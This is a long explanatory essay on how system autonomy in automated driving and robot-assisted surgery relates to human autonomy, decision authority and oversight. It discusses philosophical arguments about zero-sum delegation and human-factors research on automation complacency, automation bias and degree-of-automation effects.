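# Human and machine autonomy in automated driving and surgery: whether one grows at the other's expense

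## What autonomy means for people and for machines, and how control is divided

In automated driving, sensors and software do some or all of a driver's work: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. In robot-assisted surgery, a machine holds and moves the instruments, usually while a surgeon directs every movement. Both are now common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that China's industry ministry put the penetration of systems that steer and control speed together at 70.5 percent in passenger vehicles. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which the share of general surgery operations done with robots rose from 1.8 percent in 2012 to 15.1 percent in 2018.

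Most automated driving systems and surgical robots leave the important choices to a human. Some now make choices that drivers and surgeons used to make, and philosophers and engineers disagree about how this affects the people involved. Part of the disagreement is over words, because they use "autonomy" in at least three senses.

### Personal autonomy, system autonomy and decision authority

Personal autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are her own. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl splits this capacity into two requirements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are her own and do not come from manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means that she can make choices about important parts of her life and carry them out,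 which requires both freedom and worthwhile options. A patient who decides to have an operation because of a misleading advertisement falls short on authenticity. If she wants the operation for good reasons but cannot reach a hospital that offers it, she lacks agency.

System autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without direct human control. As Prunkl points out, it has little in common with human autonomy beyond the name. A lane-keeping program has no values, whether its own or somebody else's, and its independence is only as valuable as the task it performs. Some engineers use the word more strictly. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues reserve "autonomous" for machines that can re-plan when conditions change greatly, and call a machine "automatic" if it makes only small adjustments and fails when conditions change too much. The broader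 definition above covers both kinds of machine.

The word "autonomy" has caused enough confusion that official bodies in both fields avoid it. SAE International, the engineering association that maintains the standard scale for automated cars, lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Since 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", to stress that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) report that preference in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and argue that newer machines no longer fit that description.

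Decision authority is the power to decide what is done in a given situation, including the power to overrule others. A person or machine can hold it without doing any of the work.

Drive Pilot, a system from Mercedes-Benz, shows that system autonomy, decision authority and personal autonomy can vary separately. According to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*, the system drove at around 40 mph on certain roads, mainly in slow traffic, and the driver did not have to watch the road. System autonomy was high while the traffic jam lasted. Much of the decision authority stayed with the driver, because under the SAE scheme, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver determines when it is appropriate to switch on such a system. The system also did not decide where to go, since SAE International (2016) excludes decisions about whether, when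 and where to travel from the driving task. Whether the driver's personal autonomy suffered depends on whether she had her own reasons for letting the system drive.

The AquaBeam is a surgical robot that treats benign enlargement of the prostate with a high-pressure water jet. According to Attanasio and colleagues, the surgeon marks the outline of the prostate on an ultrasound scan, and the machine then removes the tissue by itself. The surgeon thus has authority over what is cut. The patient controls nothing during the operation, but it may still be an exercise of his personal autonomy if he understood it and chose it beforehand.

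### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International's scale sorts driving systems from 0 to 5 by how the human and the machine divide the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and responding to the road. The standard calls this work the dynamic driving task.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | The driver; the car at most warns or intervenes for a moment | The driver | The driver |
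| 1, driver assistance | The driver, with the system doing either steering or speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | The system does both | The driver | The driver, at any moment and without a prompt |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, in set conditions | The system | The driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4, high automation | The system, in set conditions | The system | Nobody; the system brings the car to safety |
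| 5, full automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system | Nobody |

The biggest change for the human comes between Levels 2 and 3, a boundary that SAE International has called a "bright line". A Level 2 driver may not need to steer or use the pedals, but she has to watch for hazards and deal with any that the system misses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes her role as "You Drive, You Monitor", the same words it uses for a car with no automation. At Level 3 she may stop watching the road, but she has to notice the car's request for help. The standard calls her the "fallback-ready user".

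Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens if no human responds. In the standard's worked example, a Level 3 car whose user ignores the request to take over might do no more than stop in its lane, whereas a Level 4 car must reach a minimal-risk condition without human help, even after a complete loss of power. According to a reseller's description, the September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) makes this contrast clearer. It says that a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction at Level 3, while no human driving is needed to mitigate risk at Level 4.

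Companies have not brought the levels to market in order. Waymo opened a Level 4 robotaxi service in 2020, before Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The guide lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026. Mercedes-Benz won the first US approval for a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, but is now focusing there on Level 2 and, after 2030, Level 4.

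A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level also doesn't determine who has final authority over the driving. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes trips on which "you will not need to drive" but may if you like from trips on which you may not drive at all. The machine can be equally capable on both, but only a passenger in a vehicle with a steering wheel keeps the authority to take over.

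### The six levels of surgical autonomy

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues adapted the driving scale to surgery in a 2017 *Science Robotics* editorial. Attanasio and colleagues later worked out what the levels mean for particular surgical tasks.

| Level | Who plans | Who moves the instruments | Who watches and steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon | The surgeon, whose movements the robot copies | The surgeon |
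| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon | The surgeon, while the robot guides or restricts the movement | The surgeon |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon, who gives the robot its specifications | The robot, for one task | The surgeon |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | The robot, for one task, updating the plan as it goes | The surgeon |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot, for a whole sequence of tasks | The robot | A supervising doctor |
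| 5, full autonomy | The robot | The robot | Nobody |

Stitching a wound shows the difference between the middle levels. At Level 1, the surgeon sews, and the robot might compensate for movement caused by the patient's heartbeat, giving the surgeon a steadier target. At Level 2, the surgeon draws the line that the stitches should follow, and the robot sews along it. A Level 3 robot would find the stitching points in the live images, propose a plan, and revise it as the tissue moves. Yang, Kang and colleagues confirm that no surgical robot has reached Level 5. Most existing robots are near the bottom of the scale.

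The same level number can leave a person with different decision authority in surgery and in driving. At Level 3, a surgical robot needs a human to approve its plan before it acts, whereas a car drives without seeking approval and the human takes over when something has gone wrong or is about to. Human supervision also continues in surgery at levels where a car's user may look away.

Even within surgery, the numbering of autonomy levels varies. Attanasio and colleagues put the surgeon-controlled da Vinci robot at 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at 1, where their scale starts.

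### When people do not do the job the level assigns them

Both scales describe jobs. SAE International states that a role follows from the design of the system and "not necessarily" from what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province and killed a family of three. The driver's formal role was to supervise, but the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the system had not detected the trailer. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

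Research on such failures relies on four terms:

- **Automation complacency** is monitoring an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, so that the person misses a failure or notices it late.
- **Automation bias** is following a machine's advice, or its silence, in place of checking other evidence, as when a surgeon takes the absence of a warning to mean that no blood vessel is near.
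- **Situation awareness** is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next.
- **The out-of-the-loop problem** is worse manual performance after a period in which automation did the work.

These are easy to confuse because a single lapse can involve several of them. A complacent driver loses situation awareness and may not have time to regain it. A supervisor whose attention has drifted from the road can need tens of seconds to recover it, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, while an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash in well under half a minute.

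### Whose autonomy is in question

The dispute concerns at least five kinds of people. Drivers and surgeons have their work taken over by the machine. Passengers include people who cannot drive themselves. Trainees, whether surgical residents or learner drivers, may lose practice they need. Patients live with the result of the surgery. In a private car, the person supervising the machine is usually also riding in it. In surgery these roles belong to different people. The surgeon is the user, as Attanasio and colleagues note, and the patient, often sedated, is the target.

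One machine can therefore affect autonomy in several different ways at once. Yang, Kang and colleagues propose placing partly automated robotic catheters in local hospitals to treat strokes. A catheter is a thin tube that a doctor threads through the blood vessels, in this case to remove a clot from the brain. Strokes caused by such blockages affect more than 690,000 people a year in the United States, and rural patients often lose time on the way to a large hospital that can perform the procedure. The system would suggest a plan for each stage, a clinician would approve it, and a distant specialist could supervise.

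This would give the rural patient a treatment option where none had been available in time, which is a gain in agency. Local staff could take part in an operation that they could not have done alone, although they would depend on the machine and the specialist for its hardest part. The specialist would keep authority over patients she never touches. A trainee has more reason to worry, because the proposal is to automate the most difficult stage first, steering the catheter up into the vessels of the brain, and leave people the easy task of entering the blood vessel. Trainees would then get the least practice at the stage that takes the most learning. All of this is a forecast, since robotic clot removal is still at an early stage of development.

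### Two views of the relationship

According to the zero-sum view, more system autonomy means less human autonomy or authority. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, whom Prunkl quotes, similarly warn that growth in artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy. They want people to be able to restrict a machine's autonomy and to take back what they have delegated.

According to the complementary view, system autonomy and human autonomy or control can rise together. Prunkl defends part of this view. She accepts that automated systems can damage personal autonomy, but argues that the damage comes from how and where people use them, not from the machine's independence itself. NHTSA's hope for automated cars also fits this view, since a vehicle that needs no driver could let some older and disabled people live more independently than they can now.

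## The argument that machine autonomy reduces human autonomy, and the replies

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence and found an explicit principle of autonomy in four. In their account, people who adopt the technology hand over some of their power to decide, so respecting autonomy means balancing the power they keep against the power they delegate. If the total amount of this power is fixed, the person loses whatever the machine gains. Prunkl points to a blunter version of this argument in a 1997 paper on automated vehicles, in which Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe wrote of a possible "transfer" of human autonomy to machines.

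### The zero-sum argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A task requires a fixed number of decisions.
2. Each decision falls either to the person or to the machine.
3. A machine becomes more autonomous by making more of the decisions.
4. A person who makes fewer decisions is less autonomous.
5. Therefore, whenever a machine becomes more autonomous, the person who uses it becomes less autonomous.

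Premises 1 to 3 resemble the way engineers have long thought about automation. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers traditionally assigned each task as a whole to either the human or the machine. Graded scales allowed for cases in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known of these scales while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In its usual summary, it has ten levels:

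| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
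| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Human decision authority does not fall steadily across the ten levels, although they look like a steady transfer of control. From Level 1 to Level 5 the computer does more of the work, but nothing happens unless the human chooses it. At Level 6 she can lose the decision by responding too slowly. From Level 7 upwards she cannot intervene before the machine acts, and the levels differ only in what she finds out afterwards. A defender of the zero-sum view could answer that the loss begins earlier, because a surgeon who chooses among three plans on a screen may never think of a fourth. The list does influence her decision, but she can still reject all three plans.

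Sheridan said that people took the levels of his scale "more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman's 2020 *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, precise definitions of autonomy in research on how people work with robots have mostly been scales of how much a human is involved in running the robot. Such a definition makes the trade-off true automatically, because a robot can score higher only if a human does less. But the trade-off then concerns only who operates the robot, and it does not follow that anyone has become less able to live by their own values.

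In premise 4, the argument moves from operating a machine to personal autonomy. Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* calls the ability to operate without outside control "functional autonomy", and points out that bees and buffaloes have it too. A bee that forages without instructions doesn't reduce the beekeeper's autonomy. Likewise, a machine with functional autonomy would reduce its user's autonomy only if it took over decisions that her autonomy depended on.

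The philosopher Paul Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, rejects the "zero-sum game" as too simple an account of how social robots affect people, since the overall effect depends on how people design, regulate and use them. He nevertheless accepts that handing significant choices to others lowers a person's autonomy. This claim is much weaker than premise 4 because it covers only significant choices. How hard to brake at a particular bend is rarely a significant choice in a person's life, whereas whether to have an operation often is.

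Formosa attributes the zero-sum view to Floridi and Cowls, which is not quite fair, because they describe the loss of human autonomy as a risk, not as a necessary result. They evidently believe that society can become more capable while people keep control. Both men co-wrote *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), and a later edition, Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People’s Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2019), includes the heading "increasing societal capabilities, without reducing human control".

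### Deciding what to delegate

Floridi and Cowls propose a remedy they call "meta-autonomy" or a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may give up a decision when other reasons, such as better results, outweigh the loss of control, but they should in principle be able to take it back. Their example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and fly by hand.

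Under the proposal, the pilot gives up control while the autopilot is on but keeps the decision about who flies. The autopilot could become capable of handling the whole flight, and she could still make that decision. Floridi and Cowls add that she cannot judge whether to hand over control unless she knows how the machine would act in her place.

How much protection this gives depends on what "in principle" means. Shneiderman's account of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that suffered two fatal crashes, shows that an override can be of little use in practice if pilots do not know about the system they would need to override. The designers of MCAS, an automatic system on the aircraft, believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and the pilots received no training in switching to manual control.

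The model also doesn't specify whose decisions it protects. Prunkl notes that "humans" could mean users, operators, citizens or everybody, and that each reading would lead to very different designs and rules. If a regulator can withdraw a driverless taxi service at any time but a passenger cannot stop the car she is in, humans can reverse the delegation even though she cannot, and a pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi never delegated anything in the first place.

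### Prunkl's argument that delegation need not cost autonomy

Prunkl goes further and argues that there is no inherent trade-off between human and machine autonomy. She separately considers the two requirements of personal autonomy, authenticity and agency.

Authenticity can suffer when a system feeds people personalised, manipulative content, but it can improve when a system helps a doctor notice a bias in her clinical decisions. Prunkl argues that whether a system distorts people's beliefs depends on how people design and use it, not on how independently it runs.

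Agency is the harder case, because delegating a task seems to mean giving up choices. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him, "Choose what you want". John buys what he likes best, or what he thinks she might need or like. He has made all the decisions in the shop, but Prunkl denies that Sarah has given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask John or is forcing her to eat what he bought. Prunkl concludes that delegation is compatible with autonomy if it is voluntary and rests on informed consent. She thinks this applies to machines almost unchanged.

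If Prunkl is right, the case is a counterexample to premise 4, since Sarah makes fewer decisions without becoming less autonomous. The case is convincing partly because little depends on the groceries. If Sarah instead asked John to decide whether she should have a major operation, and again told him to choose what he wanted, her request could be just as voluntary and well informed, but many people would say that she had given up something important. Consent may therefore be enough to preserve autonomy in small decisions but not in large ones. Prunkl could accept this, because her account of agency includes taking charge of the important parts of one's life.

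She then changes the example so that Sarah has no time to shop and has to ask John, and "voluntary" no longer seems the right word. Prunkl answers that depending on somebody does not by itself make a person less autonomous. People depend on fire, on electricity and on each other, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. What matters is whether the dependence is "legitimate and morally defensible". She expects dependence on AI systems to increase greatly and does not see this as a problem in itself.

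Prunkl gives two cases in which automated systems do undermine human autonomy: loan decisions that limit what applicants can do with their lives, and recommendation algorithms that keep people on a website longer than they would approve of on reflection. She also allows that the risks to agency may become more pressing as such systems spread. She does not think the systems' autonomy as such causes these harms, though she partly blames the unpredictability of some systems.

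A defender of the zero-sum view could reply that system autonomy and the harm may regularly occur together, even if the autonomy does not itself cause the harm. A bank that automates its loan decisions might also dismiss the staff who used to hear objections. The algorithm's independence would have allowed the bank to do without those staff, though it would not itself have wronged the applicant. Whether something similar happens in driving or surgery is an empirical question that a thought experiment about groceries cannot settle.

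### When the person cannot take the task back

After delegating this week's shopping, Sarah can do next week's herself, because she still knows how to shop and the supermarket is still open. Delegation to a machine may not stay reversible. The person's skill may fade while the machine does the work, or the manual option may disappear, as it does in a car without a steering wheel.

Irreversibility alone does not make a choice less autonomous. A man who has prostate tissue removed cannot get it back, but the operation may still be his own well-informed decision. Similarly, a woman might sell her car and move to a district served by driverless taxis, knowing that she will gradually forget how to drive. On Prunkl's criteria, she has delegated her driving voluntarily, and she accepted that this would be permanent.

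Most drivers would lose the skill in a different way. A driver who switches on an automated system each morning agrees only to automate that trip. She may understand the system well and still never consider whether she wants to become unable to drive. However many informed choices she makes about single trips, they do not amount to an informed choice about keeping the skill. If driving by hand has become unsafe for her by the time she wants to do it again, her later automated trips are less voluntary than the earlier ones, even though she still switches the system on herself.

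Other people's choices can also remove the option of driving manually. If most buyers preferred cars without steering wheels, manufacturers might stop making any other kind, and someone who had never delegated her driving would lose the option of driving herself. Her consent cannot justify this loss, because nobody asked her for it. But Prunkl's requirement of agency applies, since it includes having worthwhile options.

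How serious the loss would be depends on which options remain. Formosa uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, now or a little later. He makes decisions all day but lacks autonomy because none of his options is adequate. A person who can no longer drive is far from this position if they can summon a car to any address, but closer to it if the driverless service does not reach their village.

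Asking people whether they mind would not fully settle the matter. Formosa notes that people can adapt their preferences to poor circumstances, so a passenger who says she never liked driving may have stopped wanting to drive because she no longer could.

Prunkl's phrase "legitimate and morally defensible" is broad enough to cover all of these distinctions but does not spell them out. Floridi and Cowls offer a more definite test, that people can always take back a decision they have delegated. This is too strict, because it would rule out the choice of the woman who knowingly gives up driving for good. A better test would be whether the person understood and accepted that she might lose the ability, and whether she has another way to get what she needed it for.

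### Two axes in place of one scale

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, disputes the premises about how machines and people divide a task. He argues that one-dimensional scales have led designers to believe they must choose between human control and automation, and admits that his own textbook repeated the idea. He accuses SAE International of building the same "unnecessary trade-off" into its levels of driving automation. The criticism is only partly fair, because those levels describe who does the driving without specifying who has final authority.

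His alternative has two axes. One runs from low to high human control and the other from low to high computer automation. A device can then be high on both, high on one, or low on both. These are four of his examples:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | A bicycle, which the rider steers and balances herself | A phone camera, which adjusts focus and aperture while the user frames the picture |
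| **Low human control** | A morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals | An airbag, which inflates before anyone could intervene |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation, especially for complex, poorly understood tasks in which conditions vary. He makes exceptions for fast emergency systems, which need to act without waiting for a human, and for activities such as riding a bicycle or playing the piano, which people do partly for the satisfaction of doing them themselves.

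Pain relief shows how human and machine autonomy can both increase. With a simple drip, a patient has no control over her dose. Existing patient-controlled pumps let her squeeze a trigger when she wants more, but block further doses for about 6 to 10 minutes and limit the total over a few hours. Shneiderman proposes a more automated pump that would use sensors and machine learning to help choose a suitable dose and would explain its limits to the patient, who would still press the trigger. Compared with the drip, the machine would do far more and the patient would have more say.

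The framework is less precise than it looks. Shneiderman provides no way to measure either quantity and calls for future research on objective measures, so each placement is his own judgment. He also classifies anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, in two different ways. He first lists them with airbags as an example of low human control, then later includes them among products meant to show that high human control and high automation can go together.

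He also gives surgical robots as an example of automation that improves human control, because they let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. The precision is a real gain, but the da Vinci robot is a poor test of the zero-sum view because it only copies the surgeon's movements. Its use is not evidence that surgeons would keep control if the robot began to make decisions.

### Rival authority and non-rival autonomy

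Shneiderman places anti-lock brakes in two positions, which makes sense if each refers to a different decision. Each brake can have only one pressure at a time, so when the driver holds the pedal down and the computer briefly releases the brake, the computer overrides her. But over the whole stop, the driver has decided to brake, and she can keep steering because the wheels have not locked. The computer's authority over brake pressure therefore helps her control where the car goes.

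Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A sandwich is rival, while a radio broadcast is not. Authority over one control input at one moment is rival in this sense, because if the human and the machine disagree, at most one of them can get exactly what they want. Blending their commands does not avoid this. Suppose that a car sets its steering angle to a weighted average of the two commands:

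steering angle = *w* × (driver's command) + (1 − *w*) × (machine's command)

Any increase in *w*, the driver's share, reduces the machine's share by the same amount. Good designs for joint control may make disagreements rarer, and when the two commands match, it makes no difference who has authority. But as long as the driver and the machine can disagree, the zero-sum view is correct about authority over that input, because giving one of them more leaves the other with less.

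Extending this to a whole job requires premise 1, that the number of decisions is fixed. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) give reasons to doubt it in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, a study of projects in air traffic management, crisis management and crowd evacuation. The air traffic researchers they interviewed said that controllers currently have little freedom because procedures and rules of thumb largely determine what they do. If a machine made the small scheduling decisions, controllers could make new ones by planning further ahead and across several locations, which they have little capacity to do now.

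This evidence shows only what people expected to happen. The air traffic case rests on interviews and a workshop with four members of the project, who had an interest in its success. Følstad and colleagues also concede that simply replacing people with machines would clearly reduce human agency. In the evacuation case, one participant explained that an organisation wanting to cut costs might have each employee watch five times as many cameras. The same technology could therefore give workers time to plan or more screens to watch, depending on how the employer uses the time saved.

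Machines do not gain personal autonomy at people's expense, even when automation creates no new decisions. A driving system has no values or life plans of its own, so the driver does not lose hers when it steers. She can also lose authority over a decision in a way that serves her own values. Shneiderman mentions ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol and stop her from starting the car if she has drunk too much. Suppose a woman who worries about her drinking has one installed. When she drinks too much, the lock stops her from driving, as she intended when she was sober. If a court ordered the same lock against her will, she would lose the same authority over the ignition, but she would not be acting on a plan of her own.

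A defender of the zero-sum view might answer that a person who gives up control at every moment of her life has no autonomy left. This would be right about a person who delegated everything, including what to aim for. For anyone who delegates less than that, the number of decisions handed over is a poor measure of lost autonomy, because many of those decisions only serve aims she has set elsewhere. A commuter who wants to get to work may lose nothing she cares about when the car chooses its own lane.

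Other people, such as someone who loves driving or a surgeon whose manual skill is central to who she is, value the activity itself as well as its result. If an employer requires them to let a machine do the work, they lose something that the commuter does not, even though the machine takes over the same decisions.

### Human control at machine speed

High human control is easiest to combine with high automation when a person has time to intervene. If a phone camera focuses on a bush, the user can see this and touch the face behind it to change the focus. Shneiderman concedes that airbags, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators leave "no time for human intervention", and he rates human control over them as low.

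Automated cars act on both timescales. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second. Its user can choose a destination beforehand and ask it to stop at the next exit, but she cannot approve each correction it makes to avoid a collision. People have to control those corrections in advance, by designing and testing the car, and afterwards, by studying its failures and changing the software. Shneiderman calls for such work on fast systems, including extensive testing and continued monitoring once many people are using them.

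Such work gives humans control, but not necessarily the human in the car. Shneiderman places the car he hopes to see by 2040 high on both axes, but he expects drivers to need less control as safety systems improve. He also expects regional centres, similar to air traffic control, to supervise thousands of cars and adjust their speeds to the weather. If the staff in these centres count towards human control, the car could score highly on human control even if its driver had none. His human-control axis has the same ambiguity that Prunkl found in Floridi and Cowls's use of "humans".

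Having authority is also different from being able to use it. The National Research Council chapter *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do. A scale of authority would place such an operator near the top, even though she controls hardly anything during a normal shift. The pilot in Floridi and Cowls's example is in much the same position while the autopilot is flying. Her power to switch it off protects her only if she notices in time that she should, and can still fly well enough to take over. Shneiderman acknowledges that people struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that they lose the skills they need when automation fails, but leaves both problems unsolved.

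## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

People supervising a machine that seldom goes wrong have little reason to watch it. This problem is much older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, and much of the later research tests or disputes part of her account.

### Bainbridge's account

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators who run industrial processes. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge called the watching "an impossible task".

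One obstacle to monitoring automation is attention. Bainbridge wrote that vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Another obstacle is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a weak safeguard if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

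Bainbridge saw difficulties with the obvious remedies. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would give operators something to look for, but they would stop trusting it. Engineers could have the computer make decisions at a speed and in a way that a person can follow, but this may mean giving up a technically better method.

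Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak, and a controller gradually opens the inlet valve to hold the level constant. The operator sees a steady level until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Even an operator who notices a fault at once needs time to understand it. People who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such preparation. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response rather than a human one, and that nobody should build a process if no such response was available and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

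### How a failure comes to be missed

Bainbridge's point about attention concerns a person with nothing to do except watch. Most supervisors have other things to do, and this creates a further problem, which develops in four steps:

1. The machine performs well. Check after check shows nothing wrong, and the person comes to expect that the next one will show nothing either.
2. Other tasks compete for her attention. Looking at them usually tells her something she can act on, while looking at the machine usually does not.
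3. She checks the machine less often, perhaps without ever deciding to.
4. The machine fails between two checks, and she finds out late or not at all.

The third step can do a lot of damage in a short time. If a fault becomes harmful 20 seconds after it begins, an operator who checks the relevant gauge every 10 seconds will always see it in time. If she checks once a minute, she will see only about a third of such faults in time, though she may still feel that she is monitoring the system.

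Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiment on this process, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people performed a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

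For some participants, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency, and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how such complacency affects performance.

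The study compared constant with variable reliability, and the constant group, which did worse, included people whose automated routine was always poor. The result therefore does not show that people watch a machine less simply because it is better. The routine's steadiness seems to have mattered, perhaps because a machine whose reliability keeps changing reminds people to check it.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently spot the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management took their attention. This result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and her limit applies to displays on which very little happens. A supervisor of a highly reliable system could lose concentration when monitoring is her only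 task, and could also miss failures when other tasks take her attention.

### Experts, practice and instructions

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier studies and found that both novices and experts became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome this complacency. The problem therefore doesn't seem limited to student volunteers in a laboratory, who might watch a machine carelessly because nothing is at stake.

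The review reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems that the machine has not pointed out and to act on its advice when it is wrong. It found that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Hospitals and airlines therefore cannot assume that a second person will catch what the first one misses, since both may be relying on the same machine.

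Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. In their model, the outcome depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. This makes it less surprising that telling people to watch the machine more closely does not help much, since a busy person still has just as many other things to watch.

Reports from working pilots also point to competing tasks as a reason for poor monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of aviation research, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992 that involved a loss of situation awareness. The most common problem was a failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was categorized separately. Incident reports cannot show how often pilots are distracted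 without an incident, but they do show that the pattern found in the laboratory also occurs in professional work.

A machine's failure does not necessarily make people rely on it less. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could classify characters as letters or numbers themselves or let an automatic system do it. The proportion who used the system did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Not everyone trusted the automation too much, however, since no more than half of the students used it even when their workload was high.

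### More automation, better routine performance and worse recovery

The 1993 experiment varied how reliably a machine did one job. A related question is what happens when a machine does more of the job, which researchers call a higher "degree of automation". The degree rises as the machine moves from collecting information to interpreting it, then choosing an action, then carrying it out. It also rises when the machine does more within one of these stages.

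In 2014 a team that included Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing at least two degrees of automation. Their hypothesis was the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues apply it to a computer that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but when it fails, they should do worse than surgeons who had less help.

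The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
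| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation broke down. Results varied a lot between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it got worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The correlations also do not show how much performance changed, because the rankings recorded only which differences were statistically significant.

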